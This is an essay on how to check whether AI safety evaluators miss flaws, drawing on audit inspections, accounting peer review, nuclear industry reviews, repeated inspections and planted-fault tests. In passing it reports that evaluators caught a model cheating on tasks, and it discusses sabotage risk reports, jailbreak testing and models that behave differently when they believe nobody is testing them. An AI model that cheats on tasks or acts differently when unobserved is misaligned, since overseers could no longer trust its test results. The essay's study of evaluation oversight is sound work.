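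Inspectors of financial audits can partly rely on auditing standards to identify missing work. If the standards require the auditor to check the inventory and the file has no record of a check, the auditor probably didn't do one. No rule requires an AI safety evaluator to try a particular kind of attack, so an inspector is likely to ask whether the evaluator followed its own plan, and an evaluator could pass by writing an easy one. A gifted tester who works by intuition and keeps poor notes might do worse in an inspection than a mediocre one who completes all the paperwork.

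An AI overseer could avoid some of this by separating conclusions without enough evidence from other breaches of its rules, as the PCAOB already does in Parts I.A and I.B of its reports. If it published a rate only for the first, an evaluator would gain little by perfecting its forms. Unpredictable inspections help too. In a survey, 107 partners at large audit firms said they couldn't predict which of their audits the PCAOB would inspect, which makes it hard to prepare a special file for the inspectors. An evaluator that does only a handful of frontier assessments a year would have to assume that inspectors might read any of them, but the overseer could still keep secret which parts of the file it would read.

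### An overseer or a list of approved evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee AI evaluators, and the PCAOB is the obvious model. Its history suggests that such a body would need, among other things, a legal right to read evaluators' files. The PCAOB has this right by statute, and audit firms can't choose what it sees. Evaluators' files contain AI companies' secrets, so under a voluntary accord inspectors would need each company's consent to read them. A company could refuse, or consent only for the assessments it was happy with.

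Experienced inspectors would be hard to find. PCAOB inspectors averaged about 12 years' experience in public practice, according to research cited in Aobdia's draft, and hardly anyone has tested frontier models for that long. The first inspectors would have to come from the few evaluators and AI companies whose work they would be judging, so Kramer's question about former Ernst & Young staff would apply to almost all of them.

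An AI overseer would also have few files to inspect. The PCAOB, by comparison, looked at 64 audits from each of the Big Four in its 2025 inspections. If the overseer read ten of an evaluator's files and found unsupported conclusions in three, the true share of files with unsupported conclusions could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. For some years, a description of what was wrong with each file would be more useful than a rate.

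An overseer also has to be able to report problems without being abolished or having its leaders replaced. The PCAOB reported rising deficiency rates for three years, and soon afterwards Congress considered abolishing it and the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board. That doesn't prove that the reports led to these actions. But the public can't tell whether the low rates since then reflect better audits, and an AI overseer that depended on the goodwill of a government or the industry would eventually raise the same doubt.

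A cheaper idea is an accrediting clearinghouse, an organisation that would check evaluators before companies hire them and keep a list of those that qualify. Desai points out that the White House accord doesn't define a qualified assessor, and a clearinghouse would fill that gap. It could require enough staff with the right skills, disclosure of financial ties, and minimum access in every contract along the lines of AEF-1. It could do this on a small budget and without reading confidential files. It would probably keep out an AI equivalent of BF Borgers, the audit firm whose work broke professional standards on a huge scale, but only if it checked evaluators again after approving them. A firm can have the right staff and procedures on paper and not use them.

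We would learn even less from accreditation than from inspection about how many flaws an evaluator misses, because accreditation assesses what an evaluator is able to do rather than what it did. Accreditation could also do harm if only a few evaluators were approved and companies picked the least demanding. An overseer that reads evaluators' files is more useful, even if it can read only a few, provided it lets researchers compare its findings with the flaws that others later discover in the same models. The PCAOB had been inspecting auditors for years before Aobdia could make that comparison, and even then only with confidential data. An overseer of AI evaluators could keep the necessary records from its first inspection.

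## Can evaluators judge one another, by review or by repeating the work?

An overseer of AI evaluators would have to recruit most of its inspectors from the evaluators, because hardly anyone else has the experience. Evaluators could also judge one another without an overseer. In peer review, one evaluator reads another's files to assess how it did its work. Alternatively, a second evaluator can examine the same model without seeing the first one's results, and somebody can then compare the two sets of results. Accountants have used peer review for almost 50 years, and research on it shows where it works and where it fails.

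### How American accounting firms reviewed one another

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main association, set up peer review in 1977, after accounting scandals led members of Congress to propose that the government inspect audit firms. Löhlein (2016), in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, reports that the scheme stayed voluntary until 1988, when AICPA members voted to make it compulsory. Firms that audited listed companies then had a review every three years until the PCAOB, the government-backed regulator, started its inspections in 2004.

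Reviewers interviewed a firm's staff and read work papers from a sample of its audits, mainly to see whether the firm had good quality controls and followed them. They weren't allowed to test audits that were the subject of a lawsuit, which must have included some of the worst. They then wrote an opinion, which the AICPA published. A clean opinion meant they had found no significant weakness. They could also list weaknesses that were significant but not serious, give a "modified" opinion for serious weaknesses, or give an "adverse" opinion for very serious ones. In one adverse opinion, five of the six audits the reviewers read were substandard.

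An audit firm could be reviewed by a team that the AICPA or an association of accounting firms put together, or by another audit firm it picked. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 opinions from 1997 to 2003, of which 914 were issued by another audit firm rather than a team. The AICPA banned pairs of firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found none that had. Even so, only 41 of the 1,001 opinions were modified or adverse.

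In the best-known review of one auditor by another, Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean opinion in December 2001. Shortly afterwards, Andersen admitted that it had shredded documents about its work for Enron.

### Did the opinions carry information?

Hilary and Lennox tested this by counting how many listed clients each firm gained or lost in the year after its opinion. On average, firms with clean opinions gained 3.5%, firms with significant weaknesses lost 0.3%, and firms with modified or adverse opinions lost 6.8%. The opinions had no relation to gains and losses in the year before they came out, which suggests that clients weren't already leaving the firms with bad opinions. Clients reacted only to weaknesses that they probably couldn't have seen for themselves.

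This shows that clients believed the opinions, but the opinions could still have been wrong. In *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009) give better evidence from the files of a company that insured audit firms against malpractice claims. The weaknesses that peer reviewers reported helped to predict which firms would face claims of negligence. A claim is only an accusation, but an insurer's files are less likely than newspapers or court records to cover only the famous cases.

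Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, compared peer reviews with the first PCAOB inspections. Firms that had done badly in peer review tended to have more weaknesses in their PCAOB reports, so the two groups of reviewers partly agreed about who was weak. The groups weren't fully independent, because the PCAOB seems to have used the peer reviews to decide whom to inspect first. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that had an earlier peer review, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in the next two years. Its inspectors may also have looked harder at firms with bad peer reviews because they expected to find problems there.

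However, Zhang and Gunny found no significant link between peer review opinions and the quality of clients' accounts, although they did find that PCAOB reports could be used to identify the worst of the smaller firms. Together, the studies suggest that peer reviewers identified some weak firms, but none estimates what share of all weak firms these were.

Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB reports and found no significant effect on the number of clients that firms gained or lost. They think this is because the PCAOB gives no overall grade and often keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret, and clients had responded most to those parts of a peer review. The PCAOB may have been better than peer reviewers at finding weaknesses, but the public learned less from it about which firms to avoid. Reviewers of AI evaluators should publish an overall opinion to help the public tell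 which evaluators to avoid.

### Who should choose the reviewer?

Audit firms took advantage of being able to choose their reviewers. Lennox and Pittman found that 18 of 26 firms (69%) changed reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 283 of 881 (32%) after a better one. Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, followed the same firms from peer review to government inspection. Firms that had chosen their own reviewers tended to get peer reviews that were more favorable than their later PCAOB reports, especially if the firm and its reviewer probably had an earlier relationship.

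Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers were harsher if they competed with the firm they reviewed, for example because both had offices within 50 miles of each other. They may have wanted the other firm's clients. Anantharaman's results suggest that local reviewers and those who knew the firm's industry may also have noticed more because they understood its work better. An AI evaluator's reviewer should therefore know the field well but be chosen by someone other than the evaluator under review, preferably by lot from a list of qualified evaluators.

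Whoever does the review, a firm can tidy its files beforehand. Löhlein cites a survey in which almost half of audit firms admitted working on the selected files before handing them over. A fifth had been able to choose which audits the reviewer saw, and most of those chose ones unlikely to cause trouble. AI evaluators could avoid suspicion of changing their files before a review by depositing a locked copy of each one with a third party as soon as an evaluation ends.

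### How much do peer reviewers miss?

Peer review still exists for accounting work outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction, such as audits of private companies and pension plans. According to the AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025), about 17,700 American firms are enrolled, and about 800 people lead some 6,700 reviews a year. In full reviews between 2022 and 2024, 82% of firms passed, 12% passed with deficiencies and 6% failed.

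The AICPA also checks the reviewers. After a reviewer has submitted a report, the AICPA may send an expert to read one of the audits the reviewer looked at. Reviewers don't know about this check until they have finished the review, so it shows how they normally work. The experts look only at kinds of audit that reviewers must cover, mostly audits of pension plans and of organisations that receive government money. The table gives the results for the reviews that the AICPA selected at random.

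| Year | Audits re-examined | Faulty, according to the expert | Of those, caught by the peer reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 85 | 47 | 55% |
| 2016 | 41 | 18 | 50% |
| 2017 | 54 | 21 | 62% |
| 2018 | 95 | 47 | 70% |
| 2019 | 77 | 44 | 80% |
| 2022 | 81 | 36 | 72% |
| 2023 | 62 | 23 | 52% |
| 2024 (incomplete) | 53 | 16 | 63% |

Over all these years, the reviewers caught 164 of the 252 faulty audits, or 65%. This estimates a detection rate directly, which the studies of lawsuits and lost clients can't do. The estimate is probably too high, because the experts must have missed some faulty audits and could compare their findings with the reviewers'. The table also leaves out false alarms.

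The AICPA credits its oversight and training with improving reviewers' performance. We know only from the repeated reviews that reviewers did improve greatly up to 2019, but that the samples from 2022 to 2024 average 64%, hardly better than the 61% for 2015 to 2018.

### Reviewers who share the cost of a failure

Unlike audit firms, which can profit from a rival's collapse, as they did when Andersen's clients needed new auditors, companies that run nuclear reactors can't. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 because they thought another accident at any plant could end the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The operators are also tied together financially. Under US law, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance,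 the owners of every other reactor have to contribute, potentially more than $100 million per reactor.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes engineers borrowed from other operators, watches the staff at work as well as reading documents. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the heads of the other companies do, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

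This pressure can work, though slowly. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the government's regulator shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the chief executive left soon afterwards.

INPO has also missed serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had been developing for at least four years while INPO's evaluations continued. American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979, but government regulation changed too, and outsiders can't tell how many problems INPO's teams find because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential.

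AI companies are like nuclear operators, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them. AI evaluators are more like audit firms. If one missed a disastrous flaw, the public might trust all evaluators less, but the others might also take over its contracts. A reviewer would have more reason to be careful if it had to publish its opinion under its own name and answer for it if the evaluation turned out to be badly wrong.

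### Inspecting the same nursing home twice

A second evaluation from scratch can find flaws that left no trace in the first evaluator's file. In the US, for example, state inspectors visit nursing homes on behalf of the federal government, which has to check at least 5% of those inspections each year. Usually the federal inspectors just accompany a state team, which then knows it is being watched. But for some homes, a federal team does its own complete inspection within about two months of the state's and compares the results.

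The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed these repeat inspections in 2008. In about 15% of those done between 2002 and 2007, the federal team found that state inspectors had missed at least one serious deficiency, meaning one that had harmed residents or put them in immediate danger. In about 70%, they had missed at least one less serious deficiency that could have caused more than minimal harm. Nine states had missed serious deficiencies in at least a quarter of their repeated inspections, while seven had missed none.

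The 15% figure makes the state inspectors look better than they were, because it includes homes that had no serious deficiency to miss. Suppose 30 of every 100 homes had a serious deficiency. If the inspectors missed a serious deficiency at 15 of them, they failed at half of the homes that had one.

The federal teams also had to decide whether a problem had already existed when the state inspectors came, since a home can change a lot in two months. Evaluators of AI models could avoid this difficulty by testing the same stored copy of the model and its safeguards.

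### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

When a second evaluator repeats an evaluation, the two sets of results can be used to estimate how many flaws both evaluators missed. Ecologists count fish with the same method, called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose evaluator A finds 12 flaws in a model and evaluator B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. If the two worked independently, B's ten flaws are a fair test of A, who found six of them. A's detection rate is therefore about 60%. If A's 12 flaws are 60% of all the flaws in the model, there must be about 20. In general:

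total flaws ≈ (A's flaws × B's flaws) ÷ flaws found by both

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

B found 10 of the 20, so its detection rate is about 50%. Together they found 16 different flaws, which leaves about four that neither found. Dividing A's 12 flaws by the 16 known ones would have given A a detection rate of 75%, which is too high because it ignores those four.

A found six of B's ten flaws, but ten is a very small sample, so A's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If five separate comparisons each gave this result, A would have found 30 of B's 50 flaws, and the range would narrow to about 45% to 74%.

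A larger sample doesn't help if the evaluators aren't independent. The table shows how far off the estimate can be in three invented cases where they aren't. In all four rows, A finds 12 flaws and B finds 10.

| Situation | True number of flaws | Found by both | Estimated number | A's detection rate: true, estimated | B's detection rate: true, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | 20 | 6 | 20 | 60%, 60% | 50%, 50% |
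| Half the flaws are easy for both | 20 | about 8 | about 15 | 60%, 78% | 50%, 65% |
| Neither can find ten of the flaws | 30 | 6 | 20 | 40%, 60% | 33%, 50% |
| Each is good at what the other is bad at | 20 | about 4 | about 29 | 60%, 42% | 50%, 35% |

In the second row, A finds 90% of the easy flaws and 30% of the hard ones, and B finds 80% and 20%. Both look better than they are because they often agree on the easy flaws. The third row is worse, because the results would not reveal the ten flaws that neither can find. These might be behaviours that a model shows only when it is sure nobody is testing it. An evaluator that shares its partner's blind spots will score too high, however many times they repeat the exercise.

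The last row shows the opposite error. If one evaluator specialises in hacking and the other in deception, they will rarely find the same flaw, and both will look worse than they are. The comparison is fair only if both have the same scope and roughly the same budget.

A referee also has to decide which reported flaws are the same. One evaluator may report that a model invents test results, and the other that it falsifies its logs. If the referee counted eight shared flaws in the example instead of six, the estimated total would fall from 20 to 15, and with four it would rise to 30. A flaw that only one evaluator reports may also be a false alarm, so the referee has to confirm each flaw before counting it.

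Software engineers have used the method to estimate how many bugs remain after several people have inspected a program. In a 2000 study, Lionel Briand and colleagues checked such estimates against real inspections. With too few inspectors, none of the methods they tested was accurate enough, and they could substantially underestimate the number of bugs. We would expect underestimates if some bugs are easy for everyone to find. With three or more evaluators, statisticians can partly correct for differences in how hard flaws are to find, but not for flaws that no evaluator can find.

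### What AI companies and evaluators have tried

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, which is the nearest AI equivalent of one audit firm reviewing another. Each relaxed some safeguards for the other, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models resisted some kinds of jailbreak less well than o3 did. In a test of whether models make up facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

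The exercise showed that direct competitors can give each other access and publish criticism. It revealed little about which company was better at finding flaws, because each used its own tests and nobody matched the two companies' findings against each other. The arrangement also depended on goodwill between rivals. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to its models for allegedly breaking its terms of service.

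METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, published in October 2025, was closer to traditional peer review. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe by sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with this conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. A review like this is more useful than a simple pass because it shows readers which parts of the argument are weak. But METR was assessing Anthropic's argument and evidence, so it could easily have missed dangerous behaviour that Anthropic's tests had never brought out.

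Government evaluators have worked on the same model too. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and later tested OpenAI's o1. They planned the work together and published joint reports. Working together makes sense when time is short, but two teams that share plans and results can't be used to check each other.

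The clearest apparent disagreement between evaluators is over GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, while the British institute found that it tried to cheat slightly less often than GPT-5.5. If METR's comparison included GPT-5.5, the two evaluators found opposite trends. They could both be right, since they used different tasks and may have counted different things as cheating. To find out why their results differed, each could run a random selection of the other's tasks, or both could score the same transcripts without seeing each other's scores. Scoring the same transcripts would take little work and would show how much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of cheating.

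### Could frontier evaluators do this regularly?

Peer review would be fairly easy to start. It takes far less time than a new evaluation, and the reviewer needs the evaluator's files rather than access to the model, though the AI company would have to let a second organisation read its secrets. Even with only a few evaluators, no two would have to review each other. METR could review Apollo, Apollo could review Transluce, and Transluce could review METR. But each would know that it was going to be reviewed too, and in such a small group that is a strong incentive to be lenient.

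The field's small size is a bigger problem for repeated evaluations, because the estimates depend on the evaluators being independent. Evaluators hire from the same few hundred researchers and rely on some of the same donors. METR and Apollo have both used Inspect, the British institute's free software for running tests, so a fault in it could affect all three. People from METR, Apollo and Transluce also helped to write the proposed standard for frontier AI auditing. Common standards are generally good, but evaluators who all work from the same list of tests will all miss what isn't on it. A team of outsiders, such as fraud investigators or professional hackers, might therefore be a better second evaluator than another AI safety organisation, even if they found fewer flaws.

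Evaluators also have little time before a model's release. METR had about three weeks with o3 before OpenAI released it in 2025, and a second evaluator working in those weeks would have competed with METR for OpenAI's staff and computers. But a second evaluation meant to measure the first evaluator can happen after release, using the public model or a stored copy.

Repeating every evaluation would take too much time from the few people able to do it. Repeating a random 5% to 10%, or one randomly chosen claim from each report, would take much less work. It would also give evaluators a reason to be careful every time, since they wouldn't know which work somebody would repeat. Repeat measurements of factory pollution helped keep auditors honest this way in the Indian state of Gujarat.

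OpenAI's agreements with METR and Apollo could be used to try this now. If Apollo's work on training covers the run that METR is examining, their findings should partly overlap. Each could deposit a dated list of its findings before seeing the other's, and a referee could count the flaws that appear on both lists. This would take perhaps a few days. The result would be rough, but it would be the first estimate of how much a frontier evaluator misses.

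The estimate would apply to the kinds of flaw that evaluators find fairly often. For a catastrophic flaw, usually neither evaluator would find anything, and the formula would then give 0 × 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Two clean reports could mean that the model is safe or that both evaluators missed the same flaw. Comparing the reports can't show which is true unless somebody already knows whether the flaw is there.

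## What happened when other fields planted faults to test their inspectors?

An examiner who plants a fault can tell straight away whether an inspector missed it. Examiners have tested product certifiers, airport screeners, scientific referees, forensic laboratories and software testers this way, with results ranging from almost total failure to a perfect score. To interpret a score, we need to know how many faults the examiner planted, whether the inspectors knew about the test, and how closely the planted faults resembled natural ones.

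### Fake products and undercover passengers

Energy Star is an American government label for products that use little energy, and a lot of money depends on it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also reviewed the nursing home inspections, reported in *Energy Star Program* (2010) that a single law had set aside about $300 million for rebates on energy-efficient products.

Between June 2009 and March 2010, GAO investigators set up four fake companies and applied for the Energy Star label on 20 invented products. Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010) reports that all four companies easily became official partners of the programme. The programme rejected two of the products, never replied about three and approved the other 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock a foot and a half high. Real companies asked to buy two of the approved products,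 according to The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products*.

Twenty products were enough because the result was so lopsided and had a simple cause. Greg Kutz of the GAO told ABC News that many products went through "a self-certification process", which meant officials were taking the manufacturers' word (*Government Investigation Faults Energy Star Rating*, Good Morning America). An obvious fault was enough to show this, because anyone who approves a petrol-powered alarm clock can't have looked at it properly. Inspectors would have to find harder faults to show that they were good at the job. If the programme had rejected the clock, we would have learned very little about whether it could catch a fridge that used 20% more electricity than its maker claimed.

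Officials replied that they also relied on tests of products already on sale, which the GAO had not examined. The GAO submitted no genuine products, so its test did not measure false alarms, and a programme that rejected every application would have got a perfect score.

In 2015 undercover agents from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry fake weapons through checkpoints at major airports. The official results are classified, but ABC News obtained the main figure. Screeners failed to stop the agents in 67 of 70 tests, a detection rate of about 4% (Inserra, 2015, *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security*). With only 70 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 12%, but even 12% would be terrible.

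Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, told Congress that the results were the same at every airport. His team had tested each checkpoint as a whole rather than one step at a time. The team found failures in technology and procedures, errors by staff, and "layers of security simply missing".

The main objection to such tests is that they are too hard. John Pistole, who then ran the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), told Congress in 2013 that undercover testers were like "super terrorists" because they knew exactly how checkpoints worked, according to Good Morning America's *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*. He had a point, since a detection rate depends on how hard the faults are to find, and screeners would probably catch more than 4% of ordinary criminals. But the difficulty of the tests doesn't explain why whole layers of security were missing.

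### Papers with deliberate errors

Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn (1998) tested how well peer reviewers find mistakes in scientific papers. They took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected how many they found.

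Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test for the same journal to find out whether training helps. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three reports of medical trials. They then randomly assigned 607 reviewers to receive no training, attend a workshop or teach themselves from a training package. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training had only a small effect.

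Other research on training is no more encouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four training trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied a lot between trials. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Most of the factors it examined, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict who wrote good reviews. This is a reason to doubt that choosing evaluators by their qualifications would identify those who find the most flaws.

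Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of finding each error, three together would find about 66% of the errors (1 − 0.7³). In practice they would find fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. In all three of Schroter's papers, reviewers most often noticed a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

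Like DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, these scores combine finding an error with reporting it. A reviewer who spots one fatal error may recommend rejection and see no point in listing the other eight. The reviewers probably noticed more errors than they reported, but we can't tell how many more.

It's also unclear whether the planted errors were as hard to find as natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real trials, compared with the 29% to 33% of planted errors that reviewers found. But an incomplete description of a trial is usually less serious than a biased one, so reviewers may not have bothered to mention some of the deficiencies.

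### Blind cases in a Houston crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, replaced a laboratory notorious for its failures (*Science, evidence, law, and justice*). Since 2015 its quality staff, who don't work in the testing sections, have invented cases and mixed them into the ordinary work. Analysts know that the programme exists but not which cases are fake. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme's first three years.

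The staff aim for fake cases to equal about 5% of the cases each section completes in a month. For drink-driving cases, they buy blood with a known alcohol content and put it in the kits that police officers use. For drug cases, they mostly use real drugs that the police were about to destroy. For fingerprint cases, staff volunteers leave prints on objects such as crowbars, and the laboratory registers their prints in the local database under false names. Police officers have let the quality staff send in requests under the officers' names.

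The hardest part was making the cases look real. Analysts recognised 51 of the 901 fake cases that they had completed by the end of 2018. Drug analysts recognised 11% of theirs, and DNA analysts recognised none. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff started writing with the wrong hand. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another correctly identified a fake case because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it before. The laboratory gives analysts a Starbucks gift card for spotting a fake case and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. This helps the quality staff learn what gave the case away and how well they are disguising the fakes.

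Most of the supplies are cheap, although the first 400 tubes of blood cost about $16,000. Staff time is the bigger expense. Hundl and colleagues think a laboratory would need at least two people working full time on such a programme.

The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate across all kinds of work combined below about 1 in 300. But analysts had completed just 16 DNA cases, and 16 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. The laboratory also judged its own results. In one case, an analyst recovered only part of the text messages on a phone. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked that the box for a fingerprint test was ticked, and did work that made the test impossible. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases but counted neither as a failure, though an outside examiner might well have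 counted both.

The most detailed results are for firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 fake cases from December 2015 to June 2021. The table leaves out items unfit for comparison and a few bullets whose origin the staff could no longer establish.

| Which gun fired the items | Comparisons | Correct answer | "Inconclusive" | Wrong answer |
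|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

The examiners never gave a wrong answer, but when the items came from different guns they gave a definite answer only about a quarter of the time. The laboratory had chosen hard cases on purpose, and its rules reasonably allow "inconclusive" when the marks are too poor to decide, as on a badly damaged bullet. But an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would also never be wrong, so a fair score has to count these answers separately. AI evaluators could avoid errors in the same way by writing that they can't rule a danger out.

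The sample is too small to show that Houston's examiners are unusually accurate. In a much larger study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, examiners wrongly declared a match in 46 of about 5,800 comparisons of items from different guns, or 0.8%. At that error rate, Houston's examiners would have had about a 32% chance of making no such mistake in 143 comparisons.

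### Does it matter whether inspectors know?

Most forensic laboratories use declared tests, in which analysts know that the sample is a test. There is good evidence that people do better when they know. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a study of medical laboratories by the US Centers for Disease Control. Most of the laboratories got perfect scores on declared tests. When the researchers disguised the samples as ordinary work, the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower. They had been giving the declared samples to their most experienced staff, testing those samples several times, or sending them to another laboratory.

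Declared tests are often too easy as well. Scurich and Albright (2026) report in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that firearms examiners usually get 1% or less of the questions wrong in the main commercial test. The president of the company that sells it has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier, presumably because laboratories need to pass them to stay accredited.

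In 2023 the company issued a harder test. Examiners had to say whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun, and none of them did. One was obviously different, and almost everybody got it right. For the other three, 19% of the answers were false matches. Some examiners had assumed there must be a match, because tests usually have one. So a declared test can expose weaknesses if it is hard enough and the answer isn't the one people expect. The 2023 test was also flawed, because the gun had marked the bullets clearly in some kits and poorly in others. A laboratory that bought two kits could reach definite answers with only one of them. Examiners with different kits were in effect taking different tests, so comparing their scores would be unfair.

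The US body that develops standards for forensic science recommends telling analysts that fake cases will arrive, but not which ones they are. The Dutch police tried something similar with firearms examiners in 2015 and 2016, mixing 21 fake cases with 779 real ones. The examiners spotted three of the fakes because each contained cartridge cases from more than one gun, which managers normally avoid putting in the same request. Inspectors who don't know which cases are fake have a reason to treat every case carefully, so such a programme could improve ordinary work as well as measure it.

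### Using planted faults to count natural ones

Software engineers plant bugs to estimate how many natural bugs remain. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method, known as error seeding, in the early 1970s. Suppose somebody plants 20 bugs in a program, and testers who don't know where they are find 15 of them and 9 natural bugs. The testers found 75% of the planted bugs. If they also found 75% of the natural ones, the program had 12 natural bugs and 3 remain:

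natural bugs ≈ natural bugs found × planted bugs ÷ planted bugs found

9 × 20 ÷ 15 = 12

This is the same method used to count fish, with the planted bugs as the marked fish. It improves on comparing two evaluators because the examiner knows exactly how many bugs were planted. The estimate is still rough. If testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 51% and 91%, so there could be between 10 and 18 natural bugs.

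Planted bugs are also useful when testers find no natural bugs. Suppose the testers search until they have found all 19 planted bugs, and they find no natural ones along the way. If the program also had one natural bug that was as easy to find as the planted ones, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that it would be the last one found. The testers therefore have fairly strong evidence that no such bug exists.

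Mills's formula is reliable only if planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find. In each row of the table, testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and 9 natural ones, so the formula always gives 3 natural bugs remaining.

| Natural bugs compared with planted ones | Share of natural bugs found | Natural bugs in the program | Remaining: estimated | Remaining: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally easy to find | 75% | 12 | 3 | 3 |
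| Harder to find | 45% | 20 | 3 | 11 |
| Easier to find | 90% | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Researchers have compared planted and real bugs several times, with conflicting results. James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche (2005) found that bugs planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones, while bugs that software generated by making small changes to a program were about as easy to detect. René Just and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real bugs from five programs. For 73% of them, a test that exposed the real bug also exposed software-generated bugs that earlier tests had missed. But for 17%, no small automatic change could have represented the real bug.

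The most worrying result comes from Joshua Bundt and colleagues (2021), who tested eight fuzzers, tools that look for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. They ran them on 20 programs whose bugs were mostly planted. The fuzzers found many of the planted bugs but none of the 50 known natural ones. The planted bugs tended to be in parts of the program that fuzzers reach easily. An estimate based on them would have badly overstated how good the fuzzers were at finding natural bugs.

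We therefore can't assume that planted faults are a fair sample, or even guess whether they will make inspectors look better or worse than they are. The best check is to compare the inspectors' results on planted faults with their results on natural faults that someone else later finds.

### Why inspectors miss rare faults

A test that contains too many planted faults can give a misleading score, even if the faults are perfectly realistic. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The share of tools they missed rose steeply as tools became rarer.

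| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The tools in the last row were no harder to see. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and become less willing to say they have seen something. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. An inspector who found 93% of faults in a test where half the cases were faulty might find only 70% in ordinary work, where 1% of cases are faulty. False alarms usually become less common too, so the test would also overstate how often the inspector raises them in ordinary work.

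Radiologists show the same effect as volunteers. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of breast X-rays into radiologists' normal work, where very few X-rays show cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When they read the set in a separate session, in which half of the X-rays showed cancer, they missed 12%.

David Gur and colleagues (2003), however, found no significant effect when they varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays between 2% and 28%. This may be because they measured how well doctors could tell abnormal X-rays from normal ones, which doesn't change if the doctors merely become more reluctant to report what they see. Nearly all this research is about people searching pictures for a few seconds or minutes. An AI evaluator who spends weeks on one model may not be affected in the same way, but it would be unwise to assume so.

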